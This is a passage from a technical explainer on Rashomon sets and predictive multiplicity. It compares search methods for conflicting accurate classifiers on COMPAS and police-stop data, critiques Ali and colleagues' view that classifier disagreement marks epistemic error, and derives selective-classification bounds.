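The convex searches were up to about 10,000 times faster and found at most five percentage points less disagreement. The choice between the discrepancy search and the flip search mattered much more. The discrepancy search looks for classifiers that change many predictions at once, so it can miss a point if the only good classifiers that flip its prediction change few others.

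The gap was wider on real data. At a tolerance of 1%, the convex discrepancy search flagged 12% of the COMPAS cases and the convex flip search flagged 50%. For the police stops, the figures were 12% and 53%. Ali and colleagues explain that the flip search is slower but more exhaustive, because it trains a classifier for every training point.

Even the convex flip search can miss ambiguous points. The classifier with the lowest logistic loss does not always make the fewest mistakes, so if that classifier is too inaccurate, a more accurate one that flips the same point may exist.

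### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a leaf, which gives the label. With yes-or-no features and a limit on depth, the number of possible trees is finite, but ten features and a depth of four already allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees, too many to check one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a method that finds every good tree without checking all the bad ones.

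TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, so lower scores are better. The Rashomon set contains all trees whose score is at most $1 + \epsilon$ times the best score. This tolerance is relative, unlike the one used so far. For example, if the best tree has five leaves and a 30% error, and $\lambda$ is 0.01, its score is 0.35. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.385, so another five-leaf tree can have an error of up to 33.5%, and a four-leaf tree up to 34.5%.

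The search proceeds as follows:

1. An existing program finds the best tree, which fixes the limit.
2. TreeFARMS grows trees from the top and treats some leaves of each partly grown tree as final. The mistakes in the final leaves plus the penalty for all leaves so far are the lowest score that any completed version could have. If this is above the limit, TreeFARMS discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it.
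3. Some cases have identical features but different labels, and any tree must get some of them wrong. Adding these unavoidable mistakes raises the lowest possible score and rules out more trees.
4. TreeFARMS combines the remaining left and right branches wherever their joint score is within the limit.

In the example, a partial tree with five leaves whose final leaves already misclassify 34% of cases would score at least 0.39, so TreeFARMS would discard it.

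The remaining set can still be huge. For COMPAS, a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a relative tolerance of 15% gave $10^{12}$ trees. TreeFARMS saves memory by storing branches with the same score together, and can draw random trees from a set too large to store in full.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* also tests whether ordinary methods would have found the same trees. On the small Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 different trees, and three other methods, which fit trees to many subsets of the data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these four methods were too poor to belong to the Rashomon set, and Xin and colleagues conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of it.

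Later work addresses some of the limits of TreeFARMS. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an anytime method, which a user can stop early and still have part of the set. TreeFARMS and SORTeD both need yes-or-no features, so a bank would have to replace an applicant's income with a few questions, such as whether it is above $50,000. *ArborEnum* (2026) gives the first exact listing method that uses the order of continuous values. Its experiments show that a coarse set of questions can miss many trees, and therefore some of the conflicting predictions.

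### Sampling by retraining

For most other kinds of model, developers have to train many classifiers and keep the accurate ones. They can vary the training settings, such as the depth of a tree or the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). They can also vary the data, for instance by training each classifier on a different bootstrap sample. To make one, they draw cases at random from the training data and put each case back after drawing it, so some cases appear several times and others not at all.

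Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how much it matters to vary the data. They created artificial points in three clusters. Each outer cluster had a single label, while the middle one was an even mix of both, so they expected good models to split evenly in the middle and agree elsewhere. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points and varied only the settings and seeds, the trees behaved alike even in the middle cluster. Just 200 trees trained on bootstrap samples of 800 points came much closer to the expected result. (The tolerance was generous, at ten percentage points.)

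The pattern was similar in American survey data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. Training every tree on the same data again revealed the least disagreement. Bootstrap samples worked well, and even revealed more people on whom the models were almost evenly split than completely new training data did.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also compared sampling with TreeFARMS on a yes-or-no version of COMPAS. The full set of over two million trees gave an ambiguity of 52%, and a sample of 500 trees gave 48%. This is compatible with the finding that sampling misses nearly all the good trees. A small share of the trees can reveal most of the ambiguous region because many trees disagree about the same people, and one tree that disagrees is enough to put a person in the region.

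A sample from the Rashomon set can only underestimate ambiguity, since adding models never removes a conflict. But it can err in either direction on measures that depend on how many models disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that sampling overestimated the share of people above a chosen conflict ratio in two data sets and underestimated it in a third. This is partly because TreeFARMS counts every good tree equally, while a sample mostly contains trees that ordinary training tends to produce.

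### Changing the weights of a trained network

Retraining a large neural network hundreds of times takes a lot of computation. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, instead start from one trained network and change it at random. One version of their method uses dropout, which switches off random units of a network and was originally used during training to reduce overfitting. When dropout is applied after training, each random pattern gives a slightly different network with almost no extra computation. Another version multiplies each weight by a random number close to 1. Earlier researchers had also used dropout after training to estimate uncertainty, but they included networks of any accuracy. Hsu and colleagues keep only those whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the original network's.

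They prove that dropout often produces good models if the dropout rate is low. The proof is simplest for ridge regression, a linear method for predicting numbers that adds a penalty $\lambda$ for large weights. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled:

1. If the best weights are $w^*$, changing them to $w$ raises the penalized loss by $(1+\lambda)\|w - w^*\|^2$, where $\|w - w^*\|^2$ is the sum of the squared changes.
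2. Dropout sets each weight to zero with probability $p$, so the expected sum of squared changes is $p\|w^*\|^2$. If $\|w^*\|^2$ is at most $B$, the expected rise in loss is at most $(1+\lambda)pB$.
3. A quantity that is never negative exceeds $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most its average divided by $\epsilon$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{the new model is in the Rashomon set}) \ge 1 - \frac{(1+\lambda)\,p\,B}{\epsilon}$$

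With $p = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, at least 90% of the new models qualify. The calculation also suggests a weakness, because a low dropout rate keeps models accurate by keeping them close to the original.

Hsu and colleagues tested the dropout method on six financial and medical data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. For the same limit on loss, dropout usually found more conflict than retraining with new seeds, and it was 29 to 306 times faster per model. A third method, which Hsu and Calmon had proposed earlier, found the most conflict. For each case, it adjusts the network's weights to favor each possible label in turn, as far as the limit on loss allows. On the four data sets with timings, dropout was about 1,100 to 5,300 times faster than this method.

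Hsu and colleagues warn that, for very large networks, dropout may reach only models near the original and find less conflict than retraining does. They suggest retraining a few networks from scratch and then applying dropout to each.

### Which random choices produce disagreement

Retraining a network can change its random starting weights, the random order in which it sees the data and any random dropout patterns it uses. To separate these effects, Apicella and colleagues trained three pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool and fixing the other two. They varied all three sources in a fourth pool. They repeated this for three tabular data sets and two image data sets, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

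On the tabular data, new starting weights caused the most conflict but usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets. This was partly because the networks' accuracy varied more, which left fewer of them within a fixed distance of the best one's accuracy. In a data set of spoken letters, for example, networks averaged about 86% accuracy whether the starting weights or the dropout patterns varied, but the standard deviation was about 1.7 percentage points for starting weights and only about 1 point for dropout. Varying all three sources together gave results close to those from varying the starting weights alone. The sources differed less on the image data.

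The finding that a larger Rashomon set need not have more ambiguity applies to sets from different training procedures. Adding models to an existing set can only raise ambiguity or leave it unchanged. This makes the result for starting weights more convincing, because those sets showed more conflict despite containing fewer models.

Apicella and colleagues chose pools of 100 networks after checking that the share within the tolerance was fairly stable at that size. They did not run the same check for ambiguity, which could keep rising as more networks are added. Ambiguity on CIFAR-10 did level off at moderate tolerances, but raising the tolerance only admitted more networks from the same pool. They also caution that their sets contain only models that these training procedures can produce.

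### Different regions from the same records

The results for COMPAS show how much the size of the ambiguous region depends on the search.

| Study | Search | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | all linear classifiers, exact | 44% |
| Marx and colleagues | 1,100 regularized linear models | 10% |
| Ali and colleagues | convex flip search | 50% |
| Ali and colleagues | convex discrepancy search | 12% |
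| Frohnapfel and colleagues | all sparse trees | 52% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | 500 sampled trees | 48% |

Only results from the same study are directly comparable. Ali and colleagues used seven features and a different baseline from Marx and colleagues, who used 18 features, so the 50% doesn't mean that Ali and colleagues' convex search finds more disagreement than an exact search. The first four rows use a 1% tolerance, while the trees had a leaf penalty.

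Marx and colleagues got the 10% by fitting 1,100 logistic regression models with different penalties on large weights. These models also gave a discrepancy of only 7%, compared with 17% from the exact search. They used the same training data and differed only in their penalties, so they covered a small part of the linear classifiers within the tolerance. The 500 trees came much closer to the full result, probably in part because Frohnapfel and colleagues varied the data as well as the settings.

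When a search finds little disagreement, it can be hard to tell whether little exists or the search missed it. Singh and Castillo studied a system that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending. They used integer programs to search for simple scoring models that performed within 1% of the best and had similar error rates across groups. All 78 models they found gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two of the models agreed on 91% of people, although the models often weighted the features very differently.

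This is far more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree about that person. For a given average error, total disagreement is highest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people, so 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people could agree as little as 54% of the time. Singh and Castillo's models mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people close to the decision boundary.

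Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped. Besides limiting the differences between groups, they did not allow a model to lower someone's risk score because of an unfavorable feature. These requirements exclude many classifiers that would otherwise be in the Rashomon set. However, they searched for fairer models, not conflicting ones, and the solver ran out of time before proving that its solutions were optimal. The figure of roughly 30% of people with conflicting predictions is therefore a minimum, and a flip search under the same conditions might find more.

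### Why agreement in a sample is not proof

Finding one sufficiently accurate classifier that flips a person's label proves that the person is in the ambiguous region, but agreement among sampled classifiers doesn't prove that the person is outside it. If 100 independently retrained networks all reject a loan applicant, the bank can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of networks from the same procedure would approve the loan. But the applicant is still in the ambiguous region if even one accurate network in a thousand would approve it, or if the only accurate network that would approve it is one the procedure never produces.

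On data from a bank's marketing campaign, Hsu and colleagues found almost no ambiguity when they retrained the network, but with dropout they found conflicting models within the same limit on loss. A developer who had only retrained the network could easily have concluded that its predictions did not depend on the choice of model. Marx and colleagues say that sampling can detect predictive multiplicity but should not be used to certify its absence.

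To certify that a point is not ambiguous, a search has to show that no equally accurate classifier in the class would change its prediction. Integer programs can do this for linear classifiers and TreeFARMS can do it for sparse trees, but a proof for one class doesn't apply to the other. None of the methods for neural networks gives such a proof. If an applicant's case is important enough, the bank can search for an accurate network that reverses the decision. This is a harder test than retraining at random, but failing to find such a network wouldn't prove that none exists.

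## The view that disagreement marks what the model has not learned

If a search finds an accurate classifier that would approve an applicant whom the bank's own model rejects, the bank knows that the case is contested, but not why. Ali and colleagues take such disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce. They attribute a mistake to chance if all the accurate classifiers make it. They developed this view to decide which mistakes a developer should try to spread evenly across groups of people.

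### Aleatoric and epistemic errors

Many methods for making classifiers fair try to equalize error rates between groups, such as black and white defendants. These are usually the false positive rate, which is the share of people with a true label of − whom the classifier labels +, and the false negative rate, which is the share of people with a true label of + whom it labels −.

Ali and colleagues object that these methods treat all mistakes alike. They distinguish aleatoric errors, which come from noise in the data, from epistemic errors, which come from a lack of data or of knowledge about the best model. If a borrower with a high income and a spotless record loses their job and defaults, approving the loan was an aleatoric error, because nearly everyone with the same features repays. Every good classifier makes such errors, so a developer who insists on equal error totals may have to offset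 them with new errors in clear cases.

The paper illustrates this with two groups of points, circles and triangles, and two classifiers that are both 80% accurate but disagree about 29% of the points. One classifier's false positive rate is 32 percentage points higher for triangles than for circles, and the other's is 25 points lower. A conventional method that equalizes the false positive rates produces a classifier that is 68% accurate and rejects many points that clearly belong to the positive cluster.

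*Designing Fair Decision-Making Systems* (Ali, 2024), a dissertation, restates the argument and adds the example of a university that judges applicants by grades and extracurricular activities. Two equally accurate classifiers accept applicants who are strong in both and reject those who are weak in both. In mixed cases, one classifier favors good grades and the other favors good activities. Whichever the university deploys, some applicants with mixed records will find it unfair. A conventional fairness method might also reject applicants who are strong in both to balance the error rates of two groups.

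### The premise of a rich enough class

The argument rests on the premise that the hypothesis class is complex enough for the data. If no straight line can separate the labels, for instance, the class has to include nonlinear classifiers. Given this premise, Ali and colleagues claim that any errors are aleatoric wherever all the classifiers in the Rashomon set agree. Since they count every error as either aleatoric or epistemic, it follows that all the epistemic errors lie in the ambiguous region. They add that the region may contain aleatoric errors too, because a borrower whose case is contested can also lose their job unexpectedly. (In the closing discussion of the dissertation, Ali says that errors in the region would "only be epistemic errors", but its main chapter on the subject repeats the more careful claim.)

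Ali and colleagues reason by elimination. An epistemic error requires either too simple a model class or too little data, and the premise rules out the first cause. They expect equally accurate classifiers to disagree about a case when there is too little data to settle it, so when the classifiers agree, they attribute any error to chance. They present the step from too little data to disagreement as an intuition and don't prove it.

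Ali and colleagues start from an existing definition of model uncertainty, the disagreement among models drawn from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over models that gives more weight to those that fit the data better. They replace these draws with the Rashomon set. Ganesh and colleagues point out that this changes what the disagreement measures, because uncertainty averages over all the models in the class, while multiplicity considers only the near-optimal ones. The two can also respond differently to new data. A posterior usually concentrates on fewer models as data accumulate, but a Rashomon set with a 2% tolerance includes every model within 2% of the best one, however much data there is.

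*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) notes that ensembles of randomized trees often include implausible models, whose disagreements can lead an active-learning algorithm to request labels where the data are merely noisy. It argues that disagreement among near-optimal models is more likely to reflect genuine uncertainty. This supports comparing only accurate classifiers, though they could still disagree for reasons other than a lack of data.

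### Choosing a classifier at random

Ali and colleagues argue that if errors outside the ambiguous region come from chance, a developer should ignore them and equalize error rates only inside it. The adjustment then affects only people whose outcome was uncertain. Ali and colleagues think this is easier to justify than changing the outcome of someone whose case was clear.

To equalize the rates, they reuse the classifiers that the search for the region has already produced. For each decision, the system picks one of these classifiers at random, with probabilities that cancel the differences between the groups. Let $E_1(h)$ and $E_0(h)$ be the two groups' false positive rates (or false negative rates) inside the region under classifier $h$, and let $w_h$ be the probability of picking $h$. The weights solve

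$$\min_{w}\ \Big|\sum_{h} w_h\,\big(E_1(h) - E_0(h)\big)\Big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h w_h = 1$$

Suppose one classifier has a gap of 30 percentage points and another has a gap of −20. Picking the first 40% of the time and the second 60% gives an average gap of $0.4 \times 30 - 0.6 \times 20 = 0$. If every classifier in the set favors the same group, no weights can cancel the gaps, so the best solution is to always use the classifier with the smallest gap. The weights only affect people in the region where the classifiers disagree, because everyone else gets the same prediction from all of them.

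With this system, two people with identical features can get different decisions. Ali and colleagues defend this because a fixed classifier would always reject some people whom an equally accurate one would accept, while a random choice gives them a chance. But the formula doesn't guarantee everyone in the region a chance. Two classifiers with opposite gaps are enough to bring the sum to zero, so the others can have a weight of zero. Someone whom both of these classifiers reject then has no chance, even if several others in the set would accept them. Ali and colleagues therefore claim only that most people in the region have a chance of a favorable decision.

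### A test with six clusters

Ali and colleagues tested the idea on the same 10,000 artificial points that they used to compare the search methods. Two dense clusters have 4,500 points each, and 5% of the points in each have the minority label. Four sparse clusters have 250 points each, all with the same label within a cluster. The table shows the clusters' centers and the predictions of two lines that illustrate the difficulty for a linear classifier. The horizontal line predicts + for every point with a second feature above 20, and the vertical line predicts + for every point with a first feature below −10. Predictions in bold are wrong for most of the cluster.

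| Cluster | Center | Points | Main label | Horizontal line | Vertical line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, upper left | (−35, 65) | 4,500 | + | + | + |
| Dense, lower right | (15, −25) | 4,500 | − | − | − |
| Sparse, upper right | (30, 65) | 250 | − | **+** | − |
| Sparse, upper right | (35, 40) | 250 | + | + | **−** |
| Sparse, lower left | (−55, 5) | 250 | − | − | **+** |
| Sparse, lower left | (−55, −20) | 250 | + | **−** | + |

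Ali and colleagues thought that only the sparse clusters had epistemic uncertainty, because more data could reduce the uncertainty there, and hoped that the ambiguous region would identify them. They trained linear classifiers on half of the points, used a quarter to select those within 2% of the best one, and tested them on the rest. They also flipped between 0% and 20% of the labels at random to add aleatoric uncertainty everywhere. In their plots, the sparse clusters remained the ambiguous ones at every noise level. A conventional fair classifier, however, misclassified many points because it was trained to equalize all the errors.

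The ambiguous region matches the areas of high model uncertainty less closely than they conclude. At a tolerance of 3%, their flip search flagged 26% of these data, but the sparse clusters contain only 10% of the points, so at least 16 of those 26 percentage points must come from the dense clusters. The stability under noise is also weak evidence, since random flips make all the competing lines worse by similar amounts.

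In this test, choosing classifiers at random narrowed the gap between the two groups' false positive rates. Inside the region found by the flip search, the gap was 30 percentage points for the most accurate classifier, 16 points when classifiers were picked with equal probability, and 1 point with the weighted choice. The weighted choice lowered accuracy from 89% to 88%. The conventional method was only 77% accurate when used to equalize false positive rates.

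The distribution of the groups made this success likely. One group makes up 80% of the sparse clusters in the upper right but only 20% of those in the lower left. The horizontal line's false positives are in the upper right and so come mostly from this group, while the vertical line's are in the lower left and come mostly from the other group. Classifiers resembling these two lines therefore have opposite gaps, and choosing between them at random can cancel the gaps.

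### Defendants and police stops

Real data may not contain such opposites. Ali and colleagues tried the method on two datasets, using linear classifiers with a tolerance of 1%. They used 5,287 COMPAS records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 5,832 stop-and-frisk records from the New York police to predict whether officers would find a weapon. In the next table, which covers the region from the flip search, each cell gives the gap in false positive rates and then the gap in false negative rates, in percentage points. A positive number means a higher rate for white people.

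| Data | Classifier | All cases | Cases with agreement | Ambiguous region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | most accurate | −19 / 33 | −24 / 54 | −11 / 15 |
| COMPAS | conventional fair | 2 / 3 | −24 / 54 | 34 / −42 |
| COMPAS | weighted choice | −14 / 26 | −24 / 54 | −1 / 3 |
| Police stops | most accurate | −28 / 12 | −24 / 17 | −25 / 7 |
| Police stops | conventional fair | 4 / 2 | −6 / 12 | 15 / −8 |
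| Police stops | weighted choice | −24 / 13 | −24 / 17 | −18 / 7 |

In the COMPAS data, the weighted choice almost removed the gaps inside the region without lowering the accuracy of 66%. But the region covers only half of the cases, and large gaps remain in the other half. Among people there who did not reoffend, the classifiers wrongly predicted reoffending 24 percentage points more often for black defendants than for white ones. Among those who did reoffend, they wrongly predicted no reoffending 54 points more often for white defendants than for black ones. The weighted choice does not change these gaps, so the two overall gaps shrink only from 19 to 14 points and from 33 to 26.

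The conventional method nearly removed the overall gaps by reversing them inside the region. Among defendants in the region who did not reoffend, the rate at which it wrongly predicted reoffending was 34 points higher for white people. Ali and colleagues see this as evidence that conventional methods can achieve overall fairness by being unfair to different groups in different regions.

For the police stops, + means that officers found no weapon, so a false negative means predicting a weapon for someone who had none. The most accurate classifier's overall false negative rate was 12 points higher for white people. Inside the region, the weighted choice reduced the gap in false positive rates only from 25 to 18 points, probably because few or none of the classifiers had a gap in the opposite direction. The conventional method left a smaller gap of 15 points, but its accuracy fell to 65%, compared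 with 73% for the weighted choice.

The choice of search also determines which errors are attributed to chance. In the COMPAS data, at least 38% of cases lay inside the region under the flip search but outside it under the discrepancy search. On Ali and colleagues' view, a mistake about one of these defendants would be aleatoric under the discrepancy search but could be epistemic under the flip search. With the smaller region, the weighted choice left overall gaps of 20 and 35 points, slightly larger than those of the most accurate classifier.

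Even if the errors outside the region come from chance, some researchers would not ignore them. In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) propose comparing both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty across groups. They show that a model can look fair by the usual measures while its predictions are more uncertain for one group. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) also divides unfairness by its source and attributes the aleatoric part to biases in the process that generates the data. Measuring aleatoric uncertainty is also useful in practice. A bank whose features predict repayment less well for one group will make more "chance" errors about that group, and may be able to reduce them by collecting better information.

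### Whether straight lines were rich enough

Ali and colleagues' premise requires a class that is complex enough for the data, but the classifiers in these experiments were linear. For the artificial data, the stated design allows a rough estimate of how much better a flexible classifier could do:

1. The dense clusters contain 90% of the points. A classifier that gives each dense cluster its majority label gets 95% of these right.
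2. Each sparse cluster has a neighbor with the opposite label, about 25 units away. The points spread around each center with a standard deviation of 10 units in that direction. A boundary halfway between the centers is 1.25 standard deviations from each, so about 90% of the points fall on the correct side.
3. The total is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 0.945$, or about 94.5%.

The linear classifiers in the experiment scored 89%. The horizontal and vertical lines in the table would each score about $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$. No straight line can do much better, because a line that separates the two dense clusters can classify only one of the two sparse clusters in each corner mostly correctly. The best linear classifier is therefore about 4 percentage points below the highest possible accuracy, twice the tolerance of 2%.

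The classifiers disagree here because straight lines cannot express the correct rule, as in the earlier example of 100 points and four best classifiers. If Ali and colleagues had generated a hundred times as many points in the same proportions, the horizontal and vertical lines would still have scored about 90.5% each and disagreed about all four sparse clusters. More data would help only a classifier that could bend its boundary between the sparse clusters. A bank in this position could spend years collecting loan records without settling any of its contested cases, because it would need a different kind of model.

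Ali and colleagues could reply that they define an error as epistemic if either more data or a more complex model could resolve it. By this definition, the errors in the sparse clusters are epistemic even if the only problem is that the classifiers are linear. Jiménez and colleagues also count approximation error, the extra error that comes from the limits of the model class, as part of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls it a systematic form of epistemic uncertainty because it persists even with infinite data, while the uncertainty that comes from a small sample disappears.

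*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a school of thought that uses these terms differently, counting all the uncertainty left within the chosen model class as aleatoric. On that view, the errors left after fitting a straight line to curved data are aleatoric, even though fitting a curve would remove them. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring both kinds of uncertainty, warns that typical ensembles treat such errors as aleatoric in practice when their model class is too restricted. It calls this wrong, but notes that the problem disappears once the models are expressive enough.

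The broad definition makes "epistemic" the right word for the sparse clusters, but relying on it here means giving up the premise that the class is complex enough. If a more complex model would correct the errors, the class was too simple. Without that premise, unanimous errors may not come from chance, because all the classifiers in a simple class may share the same bias. Suppose the 100-point example had only 10 points at (1, 1) and 30 at each of the other combinations. Classifier A would then make 10 mistakes and its rivals at least 30. With a tolerance of 1%, every linear classifier in the Rashomon set would agree with A and be wrong about those 10 points, even though their labels don't depend on chance.

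Ali concedes this point in the dissertation. If policymakers choose a simpler class because its decisions are easier to interpret, the errors outside the ambiguous region may be epistemic as well as aleatoric. This problem doesn't appear in the artificial data because the competing lines fail in different places. Where all the lines agree, in the middle of the dense clusters, the only errors are the minority labels that Ali and colleagues added at random. The experiment shows that disagreement can reveal errors caused by the limits of a simple class, but it couldn't have shown that such errors are absent where the lines agree.

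### How rich is rich enough?

A developer might try to satisfy the premise by using the most expressive model class available. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that choosing the wrong class is common and hard to detect, but hardly matters if the class is highly expressive. But it adds that when data are sparse, the model learned from such a class may be far from the best one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* says that unlimited data can remove all epistemic uncertainty only if the class is large enough and computation is no obstacle.

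Too much flexibility also makes the ambiguous region too large. A tolerance of 2% on 10,000 points allows 200 extra mistakes. A classifier that could draw any boundary could reverse its predictions for any patch of 220 points in a dense cluster. About 95% of those predictions would become wrong and 5% would become right, a net increase of 198 mistakes, which is within the tolerance. Every point in the dense clusters would therefore be ambiguous, even though thousands of similar points show which label is more likely. The claim that all epistemic errors lie in the region would be true only because the region would contain every point.

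The premise therefore requires a class of classifiers rich enough to express a nearly optimal rule but restricted enough that accurate classifiers sometimes have to agree. A smaller tolerance would also help, since it limits how large a region a classifier can relabel while still counting as accurate. Ali and colleagues say when a class is too simple, but not when it is too rich for a given tolerance.

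In the one example with nonlinear classifiers, kernel classifiers separate two interlocking crescents of points. Plots show a curved boundary and the ambiguous region that the discrepancy search found. The example includes no accuracy figures and no check of whether the errors outside the region came from chance.

Ali and colleagues say they used linear classifiers on the real data because their decisions are easier to explain and because data with many features are likely to be linearly separable. But the COMPAS data have only seven features and the police stop data have 22. The best linear classifiers got 34% and 25% of the cases wrong, respectively, so neither data set was linearly separable. Some of these errors must come from chance, since people with the same few features can behave differently, but a richer class of classifiers might correct others.

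The experiments don't test this premise. A simple check would be to train flexible classifiers on the same records and see whether they predict new cases better, especially those on which all the linear classifiers agree. If they corrected many of the unanimous errors, those errors would be epistemic, and the gaps of 24 and 54 points among COMPAS defendants might be partly due to using a linear model. If they did no better, the premise would be more plausible but still unproven, because the flexible classifiers might have had too little data.

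## The view that agreement identifies the best classifier's decision

Ali and colleagues take agreement among accurate classifiers as a sign that any remaining mistakes come from chance. A more modest result has been proved in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from a sample work on new cases. If the error tolerance is large enough for the amount of data, then wherever the classifiers in the Rashomon set agree, they very probably give the same label as the best classifier in the class. This holds even if the class is too simple for the data.

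The best classifier is the one with the lowest error on the whole population. A bank with only a sample of borrowers can't identify this classifier, but it can sometimes work out which label the classifier would give an applicant.

### Abstaining to match the best classifier

The result comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that can abstain from predicting. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) trace the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier and a rule for when to abstain. Its coverage is the share of cases that get a prediction, and its risk is the error rate among those cases. If a bank decides 800 of 1,000 applications automatically and gets 40 of those 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%.

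In the simplest setting, there is no noise and some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) illustrates this with points that an unknown straight line separates perfectly. After a few points are labeled, many lines still fit the labels. But if all of these lines put a new point on the negative side, its label must be negative, because the true line is one of them. A classifier that makes predictions only when all of these lines agree never makes a mistake.

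When labels are noisy, even the best classifier makes mistakes, so Wiener and El-Yaniv aim only to match it. They call a selective classifier pointwise-competitive if every prediction it makes matches that of the best classifier in the class. Its prediction for a borrower can still be wrong, but only if the best classifier is wrong too. To achieve this, they replace the set of perfect lines with the Rashomon set. The system uses the baseline's prediction if every classifier in the set agrees and otherwise abstains, so it abstains on exactly the ambiguous region.

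### The forced-label test

Nobody can check an infinite set of classifiers one by one, so El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, rely on the same kind of flip search that Marx and colleagues later used. For each new case $x$, they compare the baseline $h_0$ with $h_x$, the classifier with the fewest training mistakes among those that give $x$ the opposite label from $h_0$. The system abstains if the training error of $h_x$ is at most $\epsilon$ above the baseline's. Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as a share of the training points, whose outcomes the bank already knows, whereas this test determines whether the system abstains for any possible applicant.

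El-Yaniv and Wiener call the difference between the two training errors the disbelief index. When it is low, the bank's records give little reason to prefer either label. The index tends to be high where many similar training cases share a label, because a classifier can hardly change its prediction for one without getting others wrong. A more common method is to abstain on cases close to the decision boundary. But an applicant who resembles no past borrower can be far from the boundary and still have a low index.

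Wiener and El-Yaniv point out that, with noisy labels, finding even an approximately best linear classifier can be computationally intractable. Their experiments therefore use support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier that is easier to fit. They force a label by adding the new case to the training data with ten times the weight of all the other cases combined. Because the index varies a lot between training samples, they compute it on 11 bootstrap samples and take the median. This version usually made fewer errors than the distance method on medical data, but the guarantee applies only to the exact test.

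### Why the set contains the best classifier

Write $R(h)$ for a classifier's training error, as before, and $L(h)$ for its true error, meaning its error on the whole population. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in the class with the lowest true error. Suppose that every classifier's training error is within $\sigma$ of its true error. Then:

1. The best classifier can look at most $\sigma$ worse than it is, so $R(h^*) \le L(h^*) + \sigma$.
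2. No classifier in the class has a lower true error, so $L(h^*) \le L(h_0)$.
3. The baseline can look at most $\sigma$ better than it is, so $L(h_0) \le R(h_0) + \sigma$.

Together these give

$$R(h^*) \le R(h_0) + 2\sigma$$

If $\epsilon$ is at least $2\sigma$, the best classifier $h^*$ is therefore in the Rashomon set. Wherever the whole set agrees on a label, $h^*$ predicts that label. If several classifiers tie for best, the argument applies to each of them.

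In practice the supposition about $\sigma$ holds only with a certain probability, such as 95%, which applies to the training sample and not to individual applicants. If the bank's sample is among the 95% that satisfy the supposition, the guarantee covers every future applicant, but otherwise the shared label may differ from the best classifier's for many applicants. The argument also assumes that past borrowers and new applicants come from the same population, so a recession could invalidate it.

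### A thousand classifiers and 10,000 loans

To apply the guarantee, the bank needs a value for $\sigma$. For a single classifier chosen before seeing the data, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives one. The probability that the classifier's error on $m$ random cases differs from its true error by more than $\sigma$ is at most $2e^{-2m\sigma^2}$. With $k$ classifiers, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most $k$ times as large. Statisticians call this step a union bound. Setting the result equal to $\delta$, the accepted chance of failure, gives the formula that appears in the lecture notes of Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*:

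$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Suppose the bank has 1,000 candidate classifiers and wants 95% confidence. Then $\ln(2 \times 1{,}000/0.05) = \ln 40{,}000 \approx 10.6$. With 10,000 past loans, $\sigma = \sqrt{10.6/20{,}000} \approx 2.3\%$, so $\epsilon$ must be about 4.6%. If the baseline mislabels about 20% of loans, the bank must abstain whenever any candidate with a training error of up to about 24.6% disagrees with the baseline.

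For a tolerance of 1%, $\sigma$ must be 0.5%, which requires $10.6/(2 \times 0.005^2)$, or about 212,000 loans. Halving the tolerance takes four times as much data. The number of classifiers has a smaller effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With a million classifiers instead of a thousand, the tolerance for 10,000 loans rises only from 4.6% to 5.9%.

For an infinite class, Wiener and El-Yaniv measure size by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it is one more than the number of features. Ali and colleagues' COMPAS data have 5,287 records and seven features, so the dimension is 8. Even if all the records were used for training, Wiener and El-Yaniv's formula would require a tolerance of about 64 percentage points for 95% confidence. The best linear classifier misclassifies about 34% of cases, so a classifier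 could misclassify about 98% and still belong to the set. The set would include both the classifier that always predicts + and the one that always predicts −, so every defendant would be in the ambiguous region. Ali and colleagues used a tolerance of 1%, which would require about 45 million records by the same formula.

### Why the bounds are loose

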